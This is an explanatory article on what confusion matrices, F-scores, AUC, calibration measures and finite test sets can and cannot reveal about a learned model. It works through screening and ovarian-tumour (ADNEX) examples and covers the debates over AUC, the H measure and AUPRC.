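# What Confusion Matrices, F-Scores and AUC Reveal and Miss About a Learned Model

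## How is a learned model tested, and what do the standard metrics compute?

A learned model maps inputs to outputs using parameters set by training on data, rather than rules written by a person as in a conventional program. Spam filters, medical image readers and large language models are all learned models. People can learn very little from reading a large model's parameters, so developers mostly judge it by running it on cases with known answers and summarizing the results in a few numbers, called aggregate metrics. For a model that sorts cases into classes, the usual metrics are the confusion matrix (a table that counts right and wrong answers for each class), the F-score (which combines two rates calculated from that table) and the AUC, or area under the ROC curve (which measures how well the model ranks cases).

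Someone testing a model might want to know how often its outputs are right, or what it has learned that makes them right. Two models that are right equally often can easily have learned different things. For example, two detectors for a lung disease could have identical test results even though one responds to the state of the lung tissue and the other to a mark that the specialist clinic's scanner prints in the corner of each image. As long as the mark and the disease keep appearing together, counting right and wrong answers won't distinguish the two detectors.

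Flach (2019), in *Performance Evaluation in Machine Learning*, complains that many experimenters believe they can directly measure the properties they care about, for instance by inspecting a confusion matrix. He recommends thinking like psychometricians, who treat a student's ability as a hidden variable that can be observed only indirectly, through test results.

### Training, and why some data stay out of it

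*What is Machine Learning?*, course notes from Dalhousie University, contrasts writing a program's rules by hand with learning them from examples. A bank's programmer might write a rule that flags a customer as risky if the balance is below zero and the account is more than thirty days overdue. In machine learning, the developer instead supplies examples that each pair an input, such as a student's grades and activity logs, with a label, such as whether the student finished the next week's quiz. An algorithm then searches for rules that work well on those examples.

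A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. In outline, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network and uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the labels. It then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, shifts every parameter slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch. After many rounds, the outputs match the labels well. Nobody has to specify which features of the input the network should use, so it can come to rely on any that lower the loss.

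A model's good fit to its training examples is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. A program that simply stored every training example and looked up its label would score 100% on them but couldn't label any other case. Real models can have a milder form of this problem, called overfitting. A Stanford course chapter, *Trees, Validation, and Bias-Variance*, illustrates it with Airbnb listings, comparing six sets of features that range from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms alone to a set that includes every pairwise combination. Adding features always improves the fit to the training data, so the developer can't use that fit to judge whether the extra features help with new listings.

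The remedy is to hold some cases back from training. *Train-test split*, another set of course materials, recommends using data already in hand to simulate predicting unseen cases, then choosing the method that does best. Developers often split their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set that they leave alone until the model is finished. When data are scarce, they may use cross-validation, which involves dividing the data into k parts and training k times, each time testing on the part left out. Either way, the test cases must be independent of the training cases. If scans of the same patient appear in both, the test partly measures what the model has memorized.

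### Same-distribution testing

In the standard set-up, the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, usually because the developer shuffled one data set and split it into training and test cases. This is called same-distribution testing, or i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) testing.

The statistical case for it is short. Write P for the source of the cases and f for the finished model. The quantity of interest is the error rate

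R(f) = Pr( f(x) ≠ y ), for a case x with true label y drawn at random from P.

Suppose we draw n fresh cases from P and compute the fraction that f gets wrong. f has probability R(f) of getting each case wrong, so this fraction equals R(f) on average. The result doesn't depend on how f works, so it holds for a two-line formula, a network with billions of parameters or a human expert. The only requirements are that the cases come from P and played no part in building or choosing f.

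That generality largely explains why same-distribution testing became the norm. Convenience must have helped too, since one data set, shuffled and split, provides both the training and the test data. Research groups that use the same split can also compare their results. Habit probably plays a part as well. Flach observes that experimenters often inherit their set-ups from earlier studies.

However, the guarantee covers only cases drawn from P. If the hospital buys a different scanner or starts to see younger patients, the new cases come from a different distribution. This difference between the cases used for training and testing and the cases seen in use is called distribution shift. When it occurs, the measured error rate may be too high, too low or still about right for the new cases, and the original test can't show which.

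### Four counts, and the rates built from them

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. It finds 80 of the sick, misses 20, and raises 198 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy. With "positive" for the disease, the confusion matrix looks like this:

| | Detector outputs "yes" | Detector outputs "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
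| Healthy | 198 false positives (FP) | 9,702 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

With more than two classes, the table has a row and a column for each class, and the cells off the diagonal show which classes the model mixes up. According to IEEE's online reference entry *Confusion matrices*, almost every single-number metric for a yes/no classifier is a function of the four counts in its table. The table therefore contains more information than any single number computed from it.

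The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right. Here it is (80 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.8%. A rule that outputs "no" for everybody reaches 99%, because it is right about all 9,900 healthy people. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox. When one class is rare, accuracy depends mostly on the common class, so a useless rule can score higher than a useful model.

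Precision and recall measure performance on the rare class. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, TP / (TP + FP), and recall is the share of genuine cases that raise an alarm, TP / (TP + FN). The detector's recall is 80% and its precision is 28.8%, so roughly seven alarms in ten are false. That could be acceptable for a clinic that follows up each alarm with a cheap blood test, but not for one that follows up with surgery.

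It's easy to push either rate up at the expense of the other. A detector that outputs "yes" for everybody has perfect recall and a precision of 1%. An ordinary average of those two figures would be about 50%, absurdly generous for a rule that does nothing. The F1 score therefore uses the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

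The always-"yes" rule gets 0.02 and the detector 0.42. For users who care more about one side, the general form is

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

where β is the number of times more important recall is than precision. With β = 2 the detector scores 0.59, and with β = ½ it scores 0.33. Nothing about the detector has changed between those two figures except the user's priorities.

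The following table compares the detector with the rule that always outputs "no", and adds other rates common in the literature. The Matthews correlation coefficient in the last row is the correlation between the true and predicted labels.

| Metric | Formula | Detector | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 28.8% | undefined (0/0) |
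| Recall, sensitivity or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80.0% | 0% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2.0% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 98.0% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 89.0% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.42 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.47 | undefined (0/0) |

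The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so the score depends on which class the tester calls positive. Treating "healthy" as the positive class raises the detector's F1 on the same 10,000 predictions from 0.42 to 0.99. The rule that calls everybody healthy again scores slightly higher, which repeats the accuracy paradox. For problems with several classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and average the results (macro-F1), which at least keeps a common class from dominating the score.

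Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of positive cases in the test set. Suppose the detector keeps its 80% recall and 2% false positive rate, but the test set has 5,000 sick and 5,000 healthy people. It raises 4,000 true alarms and 100 false ones, so precision rises to 97.6%. Precision measured on a balanced test set can therefore greatly overstate precision in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy.

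### The ROC curve and AUC

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, such as a number from 0 to 1, and answer "yes" if the score is above a threshold. The table of 10,000 cases shows the results at one threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of the 20 missed patients but add to the 198 false alarms.

A model is often tested before anyone has chosen its threshold. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) give the examples of a medical screening tool used in different clinics and a credit-scoring model used under different economic conditions. Each setting could need a different threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers all thresholds by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest.

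Flach draws an ROC curve for ten cases, five positive and five negative. From the highest score to the lowest, their true labels are + + − + + − − + − −. The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where no case is predicted positive. As the threshold drops, the curve moves up by a fifth at each positive case and right by a fifth at each negative case. It ends at the top right, where every case is predicted positive. A perfect ranking would produce a curve that goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

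The area under this curve has a neat interpretation. Five steps up and five across divide the square into 25 cells, one for each pairing of a positive case with a negative one. A cell lies under the curve exactly when the positive case in that pair has the higher score. In Flach's example 20 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 20/25, or 0.8. In general,

AUC = Pr( s⁺ > s⁻ ) + ½ Pr( s⁺ = s⁻ ),

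where s⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen positive case and s⁻ that of a randomly chosen negative one. The half comes from the geometry. When two cases tie, the threshold passes both at once, and the curve cuts diagonally through their cell.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this reading to radiologists, with a human being in the place of the model. One reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, 58 of them normal and 51 abnormal, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Each possible cut-off on the scale gives one point of the curve:

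| Call the image abnormal if the rating is | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.7% | 3.4% |
| 4 or more | 86.3% | 22.4% |
| 3 or more | 90.2% | 32.8% |
| 2 or more | 94.1% | 43.1% |

Pairing each normal image with each abnormal one gives 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs. The reader gave the abnormal image the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the same rating in 310 and a lower one in 161. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking gives 2,642 out of 2,958, an AUC of 0.893. Hanley and McNeil stress that the area equals the probability of a correct ranking however the scores are distributed in either group. They also note that a coarse five-point scale slightly lowers the area; a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911.

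The confusion matrix in the running example doesn't determine the detector's AUC. Its 100 sick and 9,900 healthy people make 990,000 pairs. In 78.4% of them, the sick person raised an alarm and the healthy one didn't, so the sick person certainly scored higher. In 0.4%, the reverse happened. In the remaining 21.2%, both people fell on the same side of the threshold, and the matrix doesn't show who scored higher. The AUC could therefore be anything from 0.784 to 0.996. Conversely, an AUC of 0.95 doesn't determine the precision at any threshold, and that precision may be very low where positives are rare.

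Scores unrelated to the label give an AUC of about 0.5, but an AUC of 0.5 doesn't show that a model is random. Flach lists that inference as a fallacy. If a model scored half the positive cases above every negative and the other half below every negative, its AUC would be exactly 0.5, even though two thresholds on its scores would separate the classes completely.

### Where the measures came from

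The confusion matrix, like the other standard measures, was first used outside machine learning. *Paradigm versus praxis* recounts that Claude Shannon's information theory used such a table to record how often each symbol sent arrived as each symbol received. The psychologists Garner and Hake then adapted it to experiments in which people sort sights or sounds into categories. The article argues that these experiments do not reveal the sensory processes behind the answers, so whether a table of outcomes reveals the mechanism that produced them was already disputed for human subjects. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning machine called the perceptron, was among the first to use the matrix to compare human and machine classification.

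Precision, recall and the F-score come from information retrieval, the study of search. This explains why they leave out true negatives, since someone searching a library gains nothing from the thousands of irrelevant documents that the system correctly excluded. The formula behind the F-score comes from C. J. van Rijsbergen's work on retrieval in the 1970s. The name "F-measure" dates from a 1992 conference on extracting information from text and was apparently taken from a different function in his book.

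ROC curves date back to radar in the Second World War, when engineers wanted to know how well receiver operators told aircraft from noise. Psychologists adopted the method in the 1950s to study the detection of faint signals, and it was later used in medicine. In 1982, Hanley and McNeil described the curves as increasingly popular in radiology. Bradley (1997), in *The use of the area under the ROC curve*, examined the AUC as a performance measure for machine learning by testing six algorithms on six medical diagnostic datasets.

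These metrics are widely used in large part because they take only seconds to compute once the labelled test cases exist. They also put very different systems on one scale. Dobson (2024) finds that comparisons with human performance go back almost to the beginning of machine learning, and that they served to attract funding agencies and users as well as to measure performance and structure experiments. Convenience can also encourage people to report every metric. Flach searched the papers of a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and found that 21 of the 32 that reported AUC also reported accuracy, although the two suit different purposes. Accuracy is appropriate when the threshold is fixed and the class mix matches the intended use, while AUC is appropriate when the threshold is undecided or the task is really about ranking.

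These calculations require no access to the inside of the system. Hanley and McNeil had only a reader's ratings and the patients' true disease status. A tester who can only send inputs to a company's model over the internet can fill in a confusion matrix as well as the engineers who trained it, and can also compute an AUC if the model returns scores.

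## What do the metrics discard from the model's own predictions?

A tester who can see only a model's outputs still has a score for every case. In the screening example, there are 10,000 scores. To compute the detector's F1, a single number, the tester compares each score with a threshold, counts the resulting decisions in a table and combines the counts into a ratio. Each step permanently discards information. AUC needs no threshold, so it keeps some of this information, but it discards other information.

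### From scores to one ratio

Suppose the detector's threshold is 0.5. Patients with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both get a "yes", and the decisions don't show how close the first came to a "no". Another clinic can't use these decisions to work out what would have happened at its own threshold of 0.2.

Thresholding also makes it impossible to check calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 people a 30% chance of disease, about 60 of them should have it, but yes-or-no predictions can't show whether they do. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, lists this as a limitation of accuracy, precision, recall and F1, because some clinical decisions require an estimate of the patient's absolute risk.

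The confusion matrix then discards which cases fall in each cell. The detector missed 20 of the 100 sick people, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 that it could have missed. A second detector with an identical table might miss the same 20 people, so that running both would find nobody new, or it might miss 20 others, so that running both would find all 100 sick people. The table also doesn't show whether the missed patients had anything in common, such as their age or the hospital that scanned them.

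*Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) points out that only two of the four remaining counts can vary independently, because the numbers of sick and healthy people in a test set are the same for every model. Given the misses and the false alarms, the other two counts follow by subtraction. Combining these two numbers into one requires deciding how many extra false alarms would cancel out one fewer miss. This trade-off differs between metrics, so the best model by one metric may not be the best by another.

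Hand and colleagues applied four standard methods (a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine) to two public data sets and ranked the methods by ten measures. The ranking changed radically from one measure to another. They complain that researchers too often choose a measure because others in their field use it, and they cite a meta-analysis in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates.

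### Three models with the same F1

The table compares three models tested on the same data, which include 100 positive cases. The last two columns give the total cost of each model's errors under two sets of prices.

| Model | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 1 | Cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
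| A | 20 | 20 | 80.0% | 80% | 0.8 | 2,020 | 220 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 66.7% | 100% | 0.8 | 50 | 500 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 93.3% | 70% | 0.8 | 3,005 | 80 |

The first set of error weights might suit a cancer screen with a cheap follow-up test, and it makes B the best model by a wide margin and C the worst. The second might suit a spam filter, where losing a real message is worse than letting an advertisement through, and it makes C the best and B the worst. The models' F1 scores are equal in both cases, so F1 gives no basis for choosing between them.

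A little algebra shows where the exchange rate is hidden. With 100 positive cases, F1 equals 0.8 exactly when

false alarms = 50 − 1.5 × misses.

If a miss is r times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm from any model on this line, counting each false alarm as 1, is 50 + (r − 1.5) × misses. The three models are therefore equally good only if r is 1.5. If r is higher, the model with the fewest misses does the least harm, and if r is lower, the model with the most misses does.

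Nobody chose the rate of 1.5 false alarms per miss, and it changes with the score. For models with an F1 of F, the rate is (2 − F)/F, which is 3 at a score of 0.5 and approaches 1 as the score approaches 1. Powers (2015) writes in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* that accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all implicitly assume equal costs for the two kinds of error. That is exactly right for accuracy, but it holds for F1 only near a perfect score. Users can change the rate by choosing β in the Fβ score, though it would be simpler to state the costs. At a score of 0.8, for example, setting β = 2 makes one miss equivalent to 5.25 false alarms.

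Because F1 ignores true negatives, Model A would also get the same score with 20 false positives among 100 negative cases as with 20 among 100,000. It would raise a false alarm for one healthy person in five in the first case and one in 5,000 in the second, a difference that matters when deciding whether to screen a whole town.

### What AUC can't detect

AUC measures only how a model ranks cases, so dividing every predicted probability by ten doesn't change it. But if the original probabilities were correct, a patient with a 90% risk now has a predicted risk of 9%.

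Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* about ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use it to choose between conservative and more advanced surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. If all of ADNEX's probabilities were divided by 100, that threshold would rule out advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk, but the AUC would stay the same.

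ADNEX has a milder form of this problem. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In a later group of 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, the AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignancies than the model's probabilities implied.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes AUC as measuring the expected performance of an ideally calibrated version of the model. The version doctors use may be worse. Conversely, a model that gave everyone in the screening example a 1% risk would be perfectly calibrated on average, since 100 of the 10,000 are sick, but it would have an AUC of 0.5 and be useless for choosing whom to examine.

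Some metrics do respond to calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. For a group in which 60% of people are sick, a model that gives each of them probability q has an expected Brier score of

0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q².

If a case has a 0.6 probability of being positive, the expected Brier score is lowest when the model predicts 0.6, where it equals 0.24. Dividing that prediction by ten raises the score to 0.53. Statisticians call a metric *proper* if its expected value is best when the model states the correct probabilities, and *strictly proper* if no other probabilities do as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. AUC is semi-proper, because the correct probabilities achieve the best possible value but so do any others that rank the cases in the same order.

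### Hand's case against AUC

Two models with equal AUCs can also be good at different things. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative cases. Model X scores 60 of the positives above every negative and scatters the other 40 at random among the negatives. Model Y scores 60 of the negatives below every positive and scatters the other 40 at random among the positives. Both AUCs are about 0.8.

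If a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 1, X does best by flagging everybody, at a cost of about 100, while Y can catch every positive case with 40 false alarms, at a cost of 40. If a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 10, X can flag only its 60 clear positives, and its misses cost 40, while Y does best by flagging almost nobody, at a cost of about 100. The ROC curves of X and Y cross, so the better model depends on which part of the curve the user needs.

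AUC has a familiar weakness when ROC curves cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects crossings to be common because developers tend to compare models that differ only slightly. He cites a study of ten data sets in which only one had a classifier that was best at every point of the curve. But his main objection to AUC would apply even if curves never crossed.

To follow it, let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a miss, with c between 0 and 1. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of negative and positive cases. The average loss per case at threshold t is

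L(c, t) = c × π₀ × FPR(t) + (1 − c) × π₁ × FNR(t),

where FPR(t) is the false positive rate and FNR(t) the share of positives that the model misses. A user who knows c can choose the threshold with the lowest loss. A tester who doesn't know c can take a range of plausible values, find the lowest loss for each and average them, giving more weight to the more likely costs.

Hand showed that AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind, with a peculiar choice of weights. The argument is easiest to see for a calibrated model. Flagging a case with probability p has an expected cost of c(1 − p), and ignoring it has an expected cost of (1 − c)p. Flagging is cheaper when p is greater than c, so the best threshold is c itself. Now weight each value of c by how often the model produces that score. The average minimum loss works out as

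2 × π₀ × π₁ × (1 − AUC).

On a given test set, then, ranking models by AUC is the same as ranking them by average loss, with weights determined by each model's own scores. Suppose 30% of cases are positive and one model's scores all lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Its AUC reflects the average loss over situations where a miss is 1.5 to 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Another model has nearly all its scores below 0.1 or above 0.8. Its AUC mostly reflects situations where a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, or a false alarm is more than four times as bad as a miss.

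The harm from a missed case depends on the disease and the treatment, not on which model the hospital is testing. Hand compares using AUC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights being measured.

His alternative, the H measure, averages the minimum loss with the same weights for every model. As a default he proposed the Beta(2, 2) distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at equal costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) replaced this default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* after hearing from researchers whose positive classes made up 2.4% and 0.032% of their data. When classes are that unequal, a default centred on equal costs lets a model score well too easily by calling everything negative.

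The new default, Beta(π₁ + 1, π₀ + 1), peaks at c = π₁. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, it gives the most weight to treating a missed fraud as about a thousand times as serious as a false alarm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos concede an "intrinsic and fundamental arbitrariness" in any such choice. They recommend that researchers report H twice, once with the default weights and once with weights based on their own view of how serious each kind of error is.

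*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) defends AUC partly by arguing that it means the same thing for every model, the probability of a correct ranking. Hand's criticism therefore doesn't affect AUC as a measure of ranking.

In their second defence, Flach and colleagues argue that it is far too optimistic to assume users choose the best threshold for their costs. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on the validation data may not be the best one on new data. If instead every value of c is equally likely and the threshold is the score of a randomly drawn case, the expected loss is again a linear function of AUC, but the weights on the costs are now the same for every model. They also argue that anyone who wants to assume optimal thresholds doesn't need H, because the area under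 the cost curve, an older graph of loss against operating conditions, already measures expected loss under that assumption.

Under the second defence, even a model that ranks every case perfectly has an expected loss of 1/4, because the random threshold so often falls in the wrong place. This figure gives both classes equal weight and uses a scale where the error rate runs from 0 to 1. Few hospitals would set a threshold at random. Most real users are probably less skilled than Hand assumes and more careful than Flach does.

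The disagreement is also limited in scope, because Hand and Anagnostopoulos call AUC incoherent only for decisions that depend solely on a case's own score and a threshold. If a clinic gives its 50 appointments to the 50 highest-scoring patients, each decision also depends on the other patients' scores, and AUC may be a reasonable summary. If the clinic has a fixed threshold and a rough idea of the misclassification costs, it would learn more from calculating the loss directly than from AUC.

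### Is the precision-recall curve better for rare classes?

When positives are rare, as when few people are sick, a high AUC doesn't guarantee good precision. People therefore often recommend replacing the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under this curve is the AUPRC.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the advice is wrong as a general rule. They start by writing the two areas in the same form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive case and E the average over such cases. Then

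AUC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

AUPRC = 1 − π₀ × E[ FPR(t) / Pr(score > t) ].

The important difference is the division by Pr(score > t), the share of all cases that score above t. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there count for much more in AUPRC, whereas AUC counts all false alarms equally.

In Flach's example, the true labels of ten cases, ordered from highest score to lowest, are + + − + + − − + − −. Swapping the third and fourth cases would improve the ranking, as would swapping the seventh and eighth. Either swap raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.84. Average precision, the usual approximation of AUPRC, is the mean of the precision values at each positive case. It starts at 0.835, and the swap near the top raises it to 0.885, while the lower one raises it only to 0.853.

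McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. The choice between the two areas should therefore depend on the intended use, not on how rare the positive class is. AUPRC makes sense when false alarms do a lot of harm and users will act only on the highest scores. But it gives the least weight to positives with low scores, which are the mistakes that matter most when misses are the main danger.

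Their third theorem concerns fairness. Suppose a population has two groups, one with a much higher rate of positives, and the model is calibrated for the low-rate group. As positives in the low-rate group become rarer, it becomes almost certain that the single correction that would raise AUPRC most lies entirely within the high-rate group. Developers who select models by AUPRC may therefore improve results for the high-rate group and neglect the other.

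A simulation of this used two groups, in which 5% and 1% of people were positive. Each step generated 15 small random reshufflings of the model's ranking and kept the one with the best AUC or AUPRC, depending on which metric was being tested. Selecting by AUC improved the ranking in both groups. Selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group but made it worse in the 1% group.

Results on real data were less clear. The team trained models on four data sets common in fairness research and checked whether a higher overall AUPRC went with a larger gap between groups. It did where the groups' positive rates were very different, but the results were mixed where the rates were similar. The fairness concern therefore seems serious mainly when positive rates differ widely between groups.

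McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from language models, to find the source of the advice. Many authors gave no source for it, and others cited papers that did not argue for it. A clinic that screens for a rare disease still needs to know its precision, but it can calculate that directly at the threshold it will use, without averaging over all the other thresholds.

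### A review of 32 measures

Van Calster's team assessed 32 measures for medical models that estimate the probability of a yes/no outcome. They used two criteria. First, a measure should be proper, at least in the weaker sense. Second, it should focus clearly on either purely statistical performance or the value of decisions, and if it assesses decisions, it has to account correctly for the harm errors cause.

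Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither. Van Calster and colleagues object that F1 ignores true negatives, which amounts to an unstated judgement about misclassification costs, and that its value is hard to interpret. AUPRC failed only the second criterion. Every measure that the team calculated from the confusion matrix without accounting for costs failed the first, including accuracy, precision, recall and the Matthews coefficient.

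That failure occurs because a false probability can produce higher accuracy than the correct one. Suppose a woman's true risk of malignancy is 30% and her clinic uses a 10% threshold for high risk. A model that correctly predicts 30% labels her high risk, which is wrong for 70% of women like her. A model that wrongly predicts 5% labels her low risk, which is right for 70% of them.

This happened with ADNEX. The researchers adjusted its probabilities to fit the 894 women, which raised them overall, and then calculated all the measures again at the 10% threshold:

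| Measure | Original ADNEX | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Malignancies observed / expected | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Recall | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Calibration was bound to improve, because the team adjusted and tested the model on the same women. Accuracy and F1 fell strikingly far. The reported rates imply that the recalibrated model found about 13 more malignancies and raised about 105 more false alarms, or roughly eight for each extra cancer. A 10% threshold means that doctors accept up to nine false alarms for each cancer found, so the change was a slight improvement by the clinic's own standard.

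Net benefit, in the table's last row, has this standard built in. For n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm subtracts a ninth of a true positive. This gives the original ADNEX a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443. That figure means little without a simple alternative for comparison, such as giving all 894 women advanced surgery, which would have a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in every 100 unnecessary advanced surgery without missing any more cancers.

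Doctors may disagree about the threshold. Clinicians from several countries suggested values between 5% and 40% for ADNEX. A decision curve plots net benefit across such a range, and ADNEX had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one at every threshold in it.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend always reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the model's probabilities for patients with and without the disease. Three of the four include plots, which show much of what the usual single numbers discard. The version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), has the same counts and recommendations.

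Other medical guidance still favours F1. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a set of reporting guidelines for orthopaedics, calls F1 and the Matthews coefficient "particularly important for imbalanced datasets". Van Calster's team thinks this confuses how rare a disease is, which is a fact about the population, with how serious an error is, which depends on the decision that the model supports. Their argument seems stronger for models that estimate a patient's risk. They don't extend it to tasks like finding lesions in an image, where true negatives aren't well defined and leaving them out may be unavoidable.

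### Averages over groups

All these metrics, including the recommended ones, are normally calculated over the whole test set. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 95%. It could be right 97% of the time for most people and 57% of the time for one person in twenty, since

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%.

Among 10,000 people, the model would make 215 of its 500 errors on the 500 people in the smaller group. Tossing a fair coin would do almost as well for that group. A model that was wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else would also have an accuracy of 95%. A group that makes up a share w of the test set can't lower the overall accuracy by more than w, even if the model is wrong about every member.

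Unlike accuracy, AUC over a whole population is not a weighted average of the values for its groups, because many of its pairs consist of a positive case from one group and a negative case from another. Flores and colleagues mention this poor decomposability as one reason for recent scrutiny of AUC. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 400 sick in the first and 100 in the second, and a model gives everyone in the first group the same high score and everyone in the second the same low score. Its AUC is 0.5 within each group, the same as guessing, but 0.70 over all 2,000 people.

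The remedy is to calculate the metrics separately for each group, as Van Calster's team did when they drew ADNEX's calibration plots by menopausal status. But the tester has to have thought of the relevant characteristic and recorded it. A patient's file usually includes age and sex, but it may not include the make of the scanner, even if a model relies on the marks the scanner leaves on images.

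## How much can a finite number of test runs establish?

The screening detector was right about 97.8% of its 10,000 test cases. A different 10,000 people from the same source would have given a slightly different figure. The detector's true accuracy, meaning its chance of being right about a fresh case from that source, is unknown, but a tester can calculate how far the measured figure is likely to be from it. A few thousand cases are often enough to estimate an average such as accuracy, but estimating the rate of a rare failure can take more cases than a tester could run.

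### The guarantee for an average

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the standard bound in 1963. Let p be the true accuracy and p̂ the accuracy measured on n test cases. Then for any margin ε,

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To find the margin for 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve:

ε = √( ln 40 / 2n ).

With 10,000 cases, ε is 0.0136, so we can say with 95% confidence that the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value. This means that if many testers each drew 10,000 fresh cases, we would expect at least 95% of them to get a figure that close.

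The bound assumes that the test cases are independent, come from the same distribution as the people the model will screen, and played no part in building or choosing the model. Each result must lie between fixed limits (here 0 for wrong and 1 for right). The margin doesn't depend on how many people the model will screen.

The inequality holds for every possible p, so its margin is usually wider than necessary. The usual approximation for the margin, 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ), gives the detector's accuracy a margin of only 0.3 points either way, since results vary little when nearly all of them are right. Its recall is much less certain because it depends only on the 100 people in the test set who were sick. The same formula gives the 80% recall a margin of about 8 points either way.

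Dependence between cases also reduces the effective size of a test set. Suppose the 10,000 cases were ten scans each from 1,000 patients, and the detector got either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. The test would contain only 1,000 independent results, and Hoeffding's margin would be 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases, and getting it down to a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million.

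### No failures in n trials

A margin of error of 1.4 percentage points is small enough to compare 85% with 90%, but too large to show whether a system fails once in a thousand uses or once in a million, since both rates are well below 1.4%.

Suppose a system runs n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest rate that survives satisfies

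(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a service that handles a million daily requests. The one-sided bound from Hoeffding's inequality is 3.9% for the same trials, so the rule of three is much tighter when failures are rare.

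Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. A company that wants to show that its software agent deletes the wrong file less than once in 100,000 tasks needs about 300,000 tasks without a wrong deletion. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n.

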